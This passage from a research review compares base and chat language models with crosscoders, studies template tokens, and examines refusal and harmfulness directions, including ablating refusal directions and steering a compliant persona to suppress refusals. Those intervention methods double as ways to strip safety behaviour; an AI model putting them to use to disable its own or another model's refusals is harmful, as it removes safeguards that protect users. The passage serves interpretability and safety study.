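The BatchTopK method removes the penalty and limits the number of active latents directly. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\|\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}\|+\|\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$ and sets the rest to zero, with $k=100$ here. Training no longer penalizes long base vectors, so it doesn't push useful ones to zero. The limit also discourages splitting a concept into two latents, because they take up two of the limited places and a shared latent takes up only one.

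Minder and colleagues counted a chat-only latent as false if its scaling ratio was above 0.6. They repeated the comparison on two Llama models.

| Model pair | Crosscoder | Chat-only latents | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 3,176 | 67.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | L1 | 1,844 | 58.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | BatchTopK | 17 | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L1 | 2,442 | 49.5% |
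| Llama 3.1 8B | BatchTopK | 97 | 13.4% |

The BatchTopK crosscoder also has more latents that are truly specific to the chat model. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest relative decoder norm in each Gemma crosscoder, 301 of the BatchTopK latents had scaling ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the L1 latents. The norm cut-off of 0.9 therefore misses many latents that are specific to the chat model by the stricter scaling-ratio test.

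The Llama results support the choice of training method but provide less evidence about template tokens. Some of Llama's template markers are represented very differently from Gemma's, and the researchers replaced several with ordinary tokens, such as a double line break.

### Chat-only latents on template tokens

In the Gemma BatchTopK crosscoder, about 40% of the chat-only latents (some 54 of 134) do more than half of their firing on template tokens. This is much more than chance would produce, because template tokens are rare in the training text. Web pages have none, and a 300-token exchange in Gemma's older format has about ten. Minder and colleagues suggest that this concentration partly explains why an earlier crosscoder, which Kissane and colleagues trained without Gemma's chat template, had fewer chat-only latents.

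Latent 4622 responds to requests for detailed information. Its peak strength was 82 when a user asked for a detailed apple cake recipe, 81 for a "lengthy" one, 20 for a "super short" one, and zero for one in a single sentence. About 93% of its firing is on template tokens. In a single exchange, these must be the post-instruction tokens, since the opening ones can't depend on the request. So tokens the user didn't write contain at least some information about the request, in this case how long an answer the user wants.

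Latent 38009 fires after the model has refused, and 97% of its firing is on template tokens. It responds to the refusal more than to the request, since it also fired on text in which the model refused to say where Paris is. Those template tokens come after the reply, so the latent's firing there can't have influenced how that reply began, although it could affect the next one. The 40% therefore includes some latents that play no part in the step from request to first response token.

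Other chat-only latents fire mostly on the user's words. Latent 14350 detects false statements. It reached a strength of 48 on a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and stayed at zero when the text placed the tower in Paris. Only 16% of its firing is on template tokens, compared with 48% for a similar latent, 62019. The chat model seems to detect a false statement where the user makes it and to still have that information at the end of the prompt, though two latents with similar triggers don't prove that one feeds the other.

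Of the fifteen BatchTopK latents that Minder and colleagues describe individually, five fire mainly on template tokens. They chose the fifteen for being easy to interpret, so this count isn't a separate estimate of the overall share of template-heavy latents. The five respond to a variety of content, including refusals, requests for detail, jokes, requests to rewrite a text and harmful content.

To test whether a latent affects the reply as well as firing on certain requests, the researchers added its chat vector to the chat model's activations throughout the prompt "How do I make cheese?" Adding the vector for latent 70149, which normally fires on requests for harmful instructions, made the model open with a refusal to provide instructions for making cheese at home, citing safety. Adding the vector for latent 20384, which responds to stereotypes about groups of people, made it open with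 a warning against stereotypes, though this took five times the latent's maximum normal strength. In both cases the model went on to explain something about making cheese.

### Adding chat latents to base activations

Steering tests one latent at a time. To estimate how much of the difference between the models the latents explain together, Minder and colleagues built hybrids of the two models. The procedure has four steps:

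1. Run both models on the same conversation, with a reply that the chat model wrote, and record their activations at layer 13.
2. Choose a set of latents $S$. At every token, start from the base activation and replace the base version of each chosen latent with its chat version:

$$\mathbf h_S=\mathbf h^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}f_j\big(\mathbf d_j^{\text{chat}}-\mathbf d_j^{\text{base}}\big).$$

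3. Put $\mathbf h_S$ in place of the chat model's own activation at layer 13 and run the chat model's remaining layers.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the resulting next-token distribution and the chat model's normal one.

The baseline is the hybrid with no latents in $S$, which has the base model's lower layers and the chat model's upper layers. It already contains all the changes that training made above layer 13, so the test measures only what is missing at layer 13. The baseline's divergence is therefore a different quantity from the divergence between the complete base and chat models.

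The researchers averaged the divergence over full responses and over response tokens 2 to 10. The baseline divergence was more than three times as high on those nine tokens as over the full response. This agrees with the curve Qi and colleagues found for the complete models on harmful answers. The replies here were the chat model's own.

Adding every latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the nine early tokens. So the dictionary captures a larger share of the difference near the start of the reply, where the difference is also larger. Adding only the half of the latents with the highest relative decoder norm reduced the divergence on the nine early tokens by 50%, while adding only the other half reduced it by 6%.

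This is good evidence that the relative decoder norm picks out latents that matter for the chat model's predictions once BatchTopK has removed most of the false cases. The norm failed to pick them out in the L1 crosscoder, where the researchers needed latent scaling to find them.

When Dumas and colleagues repeated the test with only the strongly chat-specific latents (those with a scaling ratio below 0.3 or 0.6), the crosscoder recovered about 10% to 20% of the gap. Much of the rest must come from latents that both models use to different degrees or in somewhat different directions, and from activity that the crosscoder doesn't represent.

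### Chat activations at template tokens only

A second test selects token positions instead of latents and doesn't depend on the dictionary. At layer 13, the hybrid gets the chat model's complete activation at every template token and the base model's activation everywhere else, including the request and the reply. The chat model's upper layers therefore receive information from its own lower layers only through the template.

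The resulting KL divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over response tokens 2 to 10, both lower than in the baseline, where the hybrid has base activations everywhere. Using chat activations on the template tokens removes a larger share of the divergence on the early tokens than over the full response. In the baseline, the early tokens had more than three times the divergence of the full response, but with chat activations on the template they had only 2.1 times as much.

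A few tokens can have such a wide effect because later positions can attend to them. The model predicts response token 5 from the activation at response token 4, which in this hybrid has the base model's value at layer 13. Above layer 13, attention at token 4 can bring in information that the chat model's lower layers stored at the template tokens. The same can happen at every later position, but as the reply grows, the model also has other text to attend to.

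The scores exclude the first response token because including it would make the comparison unfair. The model predicts that token from the last post-instruction token, which in this test already has the chat model's own activation, so the divergence would be almost zero no matter what the template tokens contributed to the rest of the reply. Excluding it is the right choice for comparing the two tests, but it means that neither test measures divergence at the first response token, which usually determines whether a chat model refuses or answers.

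The hybrid's early predictions still differ noticeably from the chat model's, with a divergence of 0.507 nats per token. Some of what the chat model uses must therefore be in its activations on the request and the reply, not just on the template. This fits the finding that 60% of chat-only latents don't fire mainly on the template.

The test also replaces the activations at all the template tokens together, so a drop in divergence doesn't show whether those activations helped by marking the text as a chat or by holding a summary of the request. Replacing the activations from one request with those from another would distinguish the two, and experiments on refusal have done this.

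### Differences the crosscoder misses

The crosscoder's reconstruction leaves out much that matters for the chat model's behaviour, especially over long responses. Dumas and colleagues measured this by putting either the reconstructed difference between the models or the leftover error into the hybrid. Over full responses, each recovered 60% of the gap, so by this measure the error, which the latents don't explain, is as important as the reconstruction. The two figures aren't shares of a whole, and they add up to more than 100% because the later layers don't respond in proportion to their input.

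They also trained a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference between the two activations. It recovered 88% of the gap, with 30% in the error. A version with only 2,304 latents recovered 82%, so the improvement doesn't come from a bigger dictionary. This method found many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder did. The 40% figure is therefore a share of the latents that one method identifies, not the share of the whole difference that lies on template tokens.

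The crosscoder may also favour latents that fire on template tokens. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones in crosscoders trained on Claude models. They reproduced the pattern with artificial data and a dictionary that had fewer latents than there were concepts. A shared latent reduces the error for both models, so an exclusive one has to fire often, or cover several unrelated concepts, to reduce the total error as much.

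That work used the L1 penalty, but BatchTopK has a similar bias. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total. It takes priority over a chat-only latent that reduces the chat model's error by 1.0 and doesn't change the base model's error.

Template tokens occur in every chat, so a chat-specific feature that fires on them fires more often than one that responds to a particular word in an unusual request. The bias towards frequent features could therefore inflate the share of template latents, though nobody appears to have measured by how much. The template test avoids this problem because it uses the chat model's activations as they are.

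Later work confirms that standard crosscoders miss real changes. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) used artificial data with known concepts and found that crosscoders learn concepts exclusive to one model later in training than shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model recovered more of the exclusive concepts, but usually with more false positives. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared methods on ten models with narrow, known changes. Its variant found a relevant latent in all ten, while standard BatchTopK crosscoders failed on several.

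The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new places, because both can produce a latent with a long chat vector and a short base vector. For example, if the base model already represents refusal and chat training makes that representation fire on the post-instruction tokens of a harmful request, the crosscoder may classify the result as chat-only. In that case, "chat-only" describes where the feature appears, and the concept may well come from pretraining.

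The template result comes from a single layer of one small model, and other layers could give a different result. Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of the base Gemma 2 2B model with the chat model's layers one after another and asked each mixture who had trained it. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions. Replies from the early mixtures identified the model as ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, and the replies named Google only when the replacement reached layers 20 to 25.

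## What does a chat model compute between the request and its reply?

The template test on Gemma 2 2B did not show whether the template tokens only mark the text as a chat or also hold a summary of the request. Experiments on refusal can distinguish these possibilities. A chat model answers some requests and refuses others within the same template, so any difference in activations at the same template token must come from the request.

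### A direction taken from the template tokens

In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues looked for that difference at the post-instruction tokens (positions 10 to 14 in the earlier example), and much later work has done the same. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, give two reasons for this choice: these tokens hold less of a request's particular content, and they are where the model prepares its first output token. Comparing activations on the user's own words would pick up many differences in vocabulary, because words like "virus" and "speech" start out as different vectors, whereas a line break is the same token in every prompt.

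The method is a difference of means. Arditi and colleagues ran each chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. At each post-instruction position $i$ and layer $l$, they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf r_i^{(l)}=\frac{1}{128}\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{harmful}}\mathbf x_i^{(l)}(q)\;-\;\frac{1}{128}\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{harmless}}\mathbf x_i^{(l)}(q).$$

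Topic, wording and length vary within both sets and largely average out, leaving whatever separates the two sets. Gemma 2B has 18 layers and five post-instruction tokens, which gives 90 vectors, one for each pair of layer and token. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a further set of requests. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a vector might control refusal just by changing the probability of a word such as "I".

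The vector they kept is the model's refusal direction. They found one in each of 13 chat models, which ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Nine of the directions came from the last post-instruction token. Gemma 2B's came from the word "model", and those of Yi 6B and two Llama 3 models came from the end-of-turn marker. In those three models, the information that best controlled refusal was already present at the first token after the request.

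Adding the vector to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. When asked for three benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Removing the vector's direction from the activations of Llama 3 8B cut its refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 1%. So the direction has a causal role in refusal. But because both interventions acted at every token position, they can't be used to determine where in the prompt the direction affects refusal.

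The vector's name is also provisional. The model refuses the harmful requests in one set and answers the harmless requests in the other, so the vector could represent harm as easily as refusal, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge.

### Two routes to the last template token

Leong and colleagues tested the token positions directly. They call the suspected over-reliance on the post-instruction tokens "template-anchored safety alignment". They studied six chat models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same token length so that the positions lined up.

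They began with attention. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. At a given position, a head assigns a weight to every position up to that one, and the weights add up to 1. The head then collects a vector called a value from each position, in proportion to the weight. Leong and colleagues took the weights at the last post-instruction token and added them up separately over the request and over the template. A head's attention shift for a region $R$ is

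$$\delta_R=\alpha_R^{\text{harmful}}-\alpha_R^{\text{harmless}},$$

where $\alpha_R$ is its average total weight on that region.

In all six models, attention in some heads shifted strongly towards the template on harmful requests, and in some it shifted strongly away from the request. In one head of Llama 3 8B, attention moved from the word "tea" in a harmless request to the template word "assistant" when the request was harmful. The two shifts are largely one finding, because attention weights add up to 1 and most of the weight the template gains comes from the request. The shift also does not show whether the values collected from the template affect the reply.

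To find that out, they used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run with those from another. Generating and judging a full reply after every replacement would have taken too long, so they used a probe, a direction that turns an activation into a single score. They built it by a difference of means at the last layer $L$ and the last template token $T$, this time subtracting the harmful average from the harmless one. With $\mathbf d^{+}$ for the result, the compliance score is

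$$m(q)=\mathbf x_T^{(L)}(q)\cdot\mathbf d^{+}.$$

A high score means that the activation resembles those for requests the model answers. The probe averaged 98.7% accuracy in cross-validation. The researchers fitted it to kinds of request, not to the model's replies. This distinction rarely matters for this dataset because chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, but it matters a good deal for interpreting the result.

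They then ran each harmful request and swapped in values from its harmless partner, either at the request positions or at the template positions. The normalized indirect effect expresses the change in score as a fraction of the full gap between the two requests. Written so that a complete reversal counts as 1, it is

$$\mathrm{NIE}_R=\frac{m(\text{harmful, with harmless values in }R)-m(\text{harmful})}{m(\text{harmless})-m(\text{harmful})}.$$

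For example, if the harmful request scores −10 and its harmless partner scores 10, a swap that raises the harmful request's score to 6 has an effect of 16/20, or 0.8. The researchers did not patch the last template token, because the probe reads it directly. They ranked the heads by influence and patched progressively more of them, starting with the most influential.

Patching the template values in a few heads moved the score far towards compliance. Patching the request values had little effect, and in most of the models the gap between the two regions remained wide regardless of the number of heads patched.

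The swap changes only what the last token collects. By then, positions 10 to 13 have already processed the harmful request, and replacing the request's values doesn't undo that. The experiment compares two routes by which information from the request can reach the last token, one directly from the user's words and one through the template tokens in between. Most of what determines the score arrives through the template tokens, so in that sense they do hold a summary of the request, at least as far as refusal is concerned.

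A result from Arditi and colleagues is in tension with this. In Qwen 1.8B, the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction at the last token normally attend to the request, not to the template. Both findings may be right, because Qwen isn't among the six models and a large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large effect. Still, chat models may not all use their templates in the same way.

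The harmfulness signal also extends into the reply. In Llama 3 8B, probes that Leong and colleagues built in the middle layers at the end of the template could distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones over the first 50 response tokens. Dependence on a few positions has a drawback, since the same study found that successful attacks on chat models weaken the signal throughout the template.

### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

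Zhao and colleagues started with a simpler test in July 2025. They left out the post-instruction tokens, so the model had to begin its reply right after the last word of the request, and counted how many harmful requests it refused.

| Chat model | Refused with post-instruction tokens | Refused without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% |

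Without the template tokens, the refusal rate fell in all three models, but each still refused more than half of the requests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the refusal signal may not form until those tokens arrive, but the remaining refusals show that this can't be the full explanation. Some of the drop may come simply from giving the model an input unlike its training data, with nothing to mark the end of the user's turn.

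Their comparison of activations is stronger evidence. Harm and refusal usually go together, so Zhao and colleagues collected cases where they come apart: harmful requests that the model accepts, and harmless ones that it refuses. Llama 3 8B, for example, refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", apparently because of the word "strangle". At each layer, the researchers took the average activation for refused harmful requests, $\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{RH}}$, and for accepted harmless ones, $\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{AH}}$. They then computed which average each odd case resembled more:

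$$s(\mathbf h)=\cos(\mathbf h,\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{RH}})-\cos(\mathbf h,\boldsymbol\mu_{\text{AH}}).$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a positive $s$ means the case is closer to the refused harmful requests. The results at the two positions were opposite.

| Request | Last token of the request: closer to | Last post-instruction token: closer to |
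|---|---|---|
| harmful but accepted | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| harmless but refused | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

Activations at the last token of the request group by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last post-instruction token group by whether the model refuses. The change must come from processing at the template tokens in between. Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens before the end of the request and every template token after the request. Activations grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last token of the request.

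These are averages, and individual requests vary. Most of the accepted harmful requests come from a different dataset than the refused ones and may be milder. That could help explain why they look harmless at the end of the template, but not why they look harmful a few tokens earlier.

Given this result, the score from the probe used by Leong and colleagues probably tracks refusal more than harm at the end of the template, which suits a measure of compliance. But probes from the template also flagged harmful text in replies where the model was complying, so they must pick up something besides refusal. The harmfulness and refusal signals are probably not cleanly separated. Zhao and colleagues present the separation as proof that a distinct harmfulness signal exists, but they allow that the two signals may be interleaved in other ways.

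### The reply inversion test

Grouping is only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues looked for causal evidence. They used differences of means to extract a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last post-instruction token. In Llama 2, the cosine between the two was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction, so counting refusals couldn't show that the directions mean different things.

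The reply inversion test gets around this by reversing the usual link between harm and saying no. After the request, the researchers added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The model should then produce an agreeable word if it treats the request as harmful and a word typical of refusals if it treats the request as harmless.

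| Request | Change to the activations | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| harmless | none | "No" |
| harmless | add the harmfulness direction | shifts to "Certainly" |
| harmless | add the refusal direction | mostly stays "No" |
| harmful | none | "Certainly" |
| harmful | subtract the harmfulness direction | shifts to "No" |
| harmful | subtract the refusal direction | mostly stays "Certainly" |

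So the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of the request, while the refusal direction mostly pushes it towards words of refusal.

The two interventions didn't cover the same tokens, which makes the comparison less controlled. Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question. They applied the refusal direction to the whole prompt, including the template, because in Qwen2 it did almost nothing when they restricted it to the request. That weak effect is evidence about where the refusal direction acts, which the experiments of Arditi and colleagues left open.

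The harmfulness signal is also more specific than the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for different kinds of harm in Qwen2. For hate, harassment and violence, the harmfulness direction had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the refusal direction averaged 0.89. When they subtracted this category's harmfulness direction from requests of the same kind, the model answered "No" every time. When they subtracted the direction for political campaigning instead, it answered "No" only 32% of the time. Several distinct assessments of harm seem to feed into a much more uniform refusal signal.

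It is less clear how stable the harmfulness signal is under further training. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on a few hundred examples of accepting harmful requests, the models' harmfulness scores for other such requests hardly changed. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of code generation, reports that harmful fine-tuning turned harmfulness-related directions by 54.4° on average (a cosine of about 0.58). These results don't directly contradict each other, because the first concerns scores for requests and the second concerns the angle between directions.

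### From the refusal signal to the first word

A refusal signal partway through the network doesn't guarantee a refusal. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied the later layers of two chat models. In one of them, the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, they strengthened a direction associated with a compliant persona at layer 20, and the refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Also adding the refusal direction at layer 14 raised the rate only to 2.6%, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 instead raised it to 65.5%. They conclude that the model computes refusal in earlier layers and expresses it in later ones, where other signals can block it.

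Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8%, but the researchers had just added the direction at that layer, so removing it largely cancelled their intervention. Removing it at layer 22 restored refusals to 85.9%, which is better evidence because two more layers had processed the altered activations by then.

The results above come mostly from models that begin their answer straight after the template. In models that reason before answering, the decision to refuse may come long after the template. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), a study of a reasoning version of Llama 8B, also found that counting stock phrases such as "I am sorry" detects refusals less reliably in these models.

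### Refusal in base models

None of the position experiments includes a base model, so they can't show that chat training created the computation they locate. Base models are trained on a lot of dialogue, and they might also gather information about a request at the line break or speaker's name that follows it.

In their one comparison with base models, Arditi and colleagues ran four chat models and their base versions on harmful and harmless requests, and measured how closely the activations aligned with each chat model's refusal direction. The alignment was high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones in both versions. They infer that the direction already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it.

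They took this measurement at a line break added directly after the request, without the usual post-instruction tokens. Zhao and colleagues found grouping by harm at the position next to it, so the base models may have been distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones without any tendency to refuse them.

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and counted replies that opened with a common refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests. So refusal already exists in base models, and chat training makes it much more reliable.

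Adding a refusal direction, taken from either the base model or the chat model, made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing the direction almost eliminated refusals in the base versions of Qwen and Gemma, as it does in chat models, but not in LLaMA 1. LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt or claimed not to understand, while its chat version gave long moral explanations.

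The difference may come from the training data. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 appeared after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include ChatGPT's refusals, and developers now often filter that text or add synthetic data. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests, although its web text predates ChatGPT. Pythia 12B, an older model with documented training data, refused 13% in a check reported in the discussion of the post. When the prompt began with a sentence describing a helpful, polite AI assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, though often by claiming that it couldn't do what was asked. The text around a request can evidently change a base model's behaviour greatly, even when the model hasn't been trained to give that text a special role.

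Base models differ in how well they handle the exact template tokens. When Kissane and colleagues used Gemma's official template, the base Gemma model mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense, so they had to replace the word "model" with "assistant" and add colons. The base Qwen model handled its template without trouble, possibly because its pretraining data already contained chat-formatted text.

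In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and chat versions of models from several families, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They found that refusal changed more than how the models represent truth or where they store facts. A direction that separates true statements from false ones was very similar in the two versions and still worked when they transferred it. The places where the models store facts barely changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, maps of these places in the two versions had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. The refusal directions differed, and while one taken from the chat model worked in the base model, one taken from the base model had limited effect in the chat model.

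Kissane and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry in LLaMA 1, where the direction from the base model failed to remove the chat model's refusals. One explanation is that the base model can already turn a strong enough signal into a refusal, while the chat model also relies on a signal that the base model lacks or barely uses. If so, chat training could build on an existing mechanism and still change it substantially.

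A comparison between a chat model and its base model also depends on how the base model was pretrained. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Before any fine-tuning, attacks succeeded against the resulting base models in 2.9% of cases with one version of the method and 1.0% with another, compared with 9.9% for an ordinary base model. Comparing a chat model with such a base model can therefore miss some of the chat model's safety behaviour, because the base model already has it.

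The base-model tests don't settle whether the summary at the template tokens is new in chat models. Answering that would require repeating Leong and colleagues' patching experiment on base models, using a plain-text layout the models can follow and requests they sometimes refuse. The closest existing evidence is Minder and colleagues' template test. It suggests a real change at these positions, but it covers replies in general and omits the first response token.

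## Do other kinds of fine-tuning show the same concentration?

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns models trained as assistants, and much of it concerns refusals. If only assistant training caused the concentration at the start of a reply, a model trained only to solve math problems shouldn't show it. Comparisons of reasoning models test this for predictions. For activations, the closest test uses models each trained on one narrow subject.

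### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

*Sparse but Critical*, published by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team in March 2026, compares the predictions of the base model Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward depends on getting the right final answer, so this training doesn't directly reward a greeting, a polite tone or a refusal. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the base model answers 8.2% correctly, the version trained with SimpleRL answers 25.5%, and the version trained with DAPO answers 44.8%.

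SimpleRL uses GRPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and lets the probability of a rewarded token rise further in a single update.

The researchers sampled 32 responses per problem from each trained model and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its predictions and the base model's at every token. Accuracy rose three- to fivefold, but the divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

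The team's method of measuring divergence makes some of these values smaller. The team cut each distribution down to the fewest top tokens that cover 70% of the probability, because the models sampled only from those. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.75 and the trained model gives it 0.99. Both distributions shrink to that one token, and the divergence is zero. Without the cut, it would be about 0.08 nats if a single other token had the rest of the probability. The team also compared estimates of the full distributions and again found near-zero divergence at the vast majority of positions, so the main result doesn't depend on the cut, though the exact shares might.

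Averaged over many responses, the divergence is highest near the start, falls through the middle and rises slightly at the end. The team links the early peak to choices about the overall approach, and the late rise to the format of the answer and the decision to stop. Qwen3-8B and Mistral Small 24B showed the same pattern after similar training. A peak at the start therefore doesn't require chat or safety training.

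This peak is harder to locate precisely than the one in chat models. The team plotted position as a fraction of response length, and responses could run to 8,000 tokens, so the first hundredth of a long response could cover 80 tokens. Individual responses also vary a lot, and high divergence appears sporadically throughout them.

The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with DAPO, one with the usual loose limit on each update and one with a tighter limit. With the tighter limit, fewer positions changed, but the average divergence at the start of the response was higher.

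### Which predictions change

Fei and colleagues found that chat models mostly differ from their base models where the base model is uncertain. This also holds for SimpleRL, but DAPO changed many predictions that the base model had made with confidence.

Even at positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1, the trained model's top token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. In about 30% of cases, both models had the same top token and differed only in their probabilities. About 5% of DAPO's top tokens at these positions had a probability below 1% in the base model, compared with almost none of SimpleRL's.

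The changed tokens are also harder to describe than the greetings and disclaimers of chat models. They include common function words, reasoning terms and pieces of equations. "The" is among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences have low divergence. Divergence seems to depend more on a word's place in the argument than on the word itself.

### Swapping tokens between the models

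A count of changed predictions doesn't show that those changes produce the better answers. To test this, the Qwen Pilot Team had two models write each response together. One model writes by default. Before each token, the program computes both models' distributions, and the second model picks the token if the divergence is above a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t\sim\begin{cases}P_{\text{second}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } \mathrm{JS}_t>\varepsilon,\\[2pt] P_{\text{default}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

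The thresholds for Qwen2.5-32B ranged from 0.03 to 0.1. The team inserted tokens from the trained model into the base model's responses, and also did the reverse. The counts below leave out cases where both models would have written the same token.

| Exam | Training method | Default writer | Tokens changed per response | Default writer's accuracy alone | Accuracy after the swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
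| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | base | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | trained | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | base | 230 (6.5%) | 5.0% | over 33% |
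| AIME 2025 | DAPO | trained | 181 (9.9%) | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

On AIME 2025, the base model with 13 swapped tokens per response did slightly better than the SimpleRL model, though with only 30 problems the difference may be noise. The tokens that led the trained models to wrong answers were mostly plausible in context, but the reasoning that followed them went wrong more often.

Some of this follows from the design. If the second model decides every token on which the two differ much, the result can't be very different from what the second model would have written alone. The team proves this for a rule that uses KL divergence as the threshold. If $N_0$ is the number of tokens left to the default writer, then

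$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{mixed}}\,\|\,P_{\text{second}})\le\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[N_0].$$

A similar bound holds for a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Enough swaps are therefore expected to recover the second model's accuracy, and the finding is how few are needed.

The team also stopped swapping after a set number of tokens and had the default model generate the rest. Because swaps happen in order, a low limit covers only the earliest disagreements. The first few swaps had a measurable effect in both directions, but accuracy kept changing gradually as the limit rose.

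In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, starting a base model's replies with five words of refusal nearly eliminated its harmful answers. The gains from reinforcement learning on mathematics instead depend on many small choices spread over the response, even though the average divergence is highest at the start.

### Supervised fine-tuning changes more positions

The Qwen Pilot Team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 worked examples from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. This changed far more of the model's predictions than DAPO did. Divergence was higher throughout the response and still had a peak near the start. More of the new top tokens came from outside the base model's top three, and more had been very unlikely before fine-tuning.

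The comparison isn't perfectly matched. The supervised model learned from another model's text, while the DAPO model learned from its own attempts. The team also measured each model on its own responses.

A separate comparison of weight changes used equal amounts of data and equal numbers of training steps for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It divided the total change in the weights by the combined size of the old and new weights. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning changed Qwen2.5-32B about 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did, and the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model about 6.9 times as much.

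In *The Imitation Game* (September 2026), GRPO likewise shifted far fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning did (0.2% against 5.5%) and left fewer marginal positions (4.8% against 15.6%).

GRPO changed fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning but raised Qwen3-4B's average score on mathematics benchmarks more, from 64.2 to 69.0, compared with 65.0 after supervised fine-tuning. In a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, supervised fine-tuning led to slightly higher scores than GRPO on general reasoning and slightly lower scores on mathematics.

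Some of the difference in shifted tokens may reflect how much training each model received. The supervised runs used about 114,000 examples and a learning rate five times as high as the GRPO runs, which used about 10,000 problems and a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The starting models in *The Imitation Game* could also already follow instructions, so they weren't base models in the usual sense. The share of shifted predictions therefore measures the effect of a later step than the one from base to chat model, and its similarity to the figure from Lin and colleagues doesn't mean the two kinds of training changed the same things. The study also doesn't break the shifts down by position, so it supports the claim about how many predictions change but not the one about where they change.

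Reinforcement learning does not always leave most predictions unchanged. *Rebellious Student* (2026) repeated the Jensen–Shannon measurement on 30 mathematics problems that the starting model solved at most twice in eight attempts. Models trained with GRPO and RLSD stayed close to the starting model at most positions. A model trained with RLRT, which reverses a teacher's signal to encourage exploration, differed strongly at many more positions. The number of changed positions therefore depends on the reinforcement learning method.

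### Traces of narrow training in unrelated text

Activations give a different kind of evidence. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines them on the first five tokens of ordinary web pages. Here, "first tokens" refers to the start of a page rather than the start of a reply, and the text is unrelated to what the model learned in fine-tuning.

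The study covers 33 fine-tuned models, built on seven chat models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example wrong advice on baking cakes.
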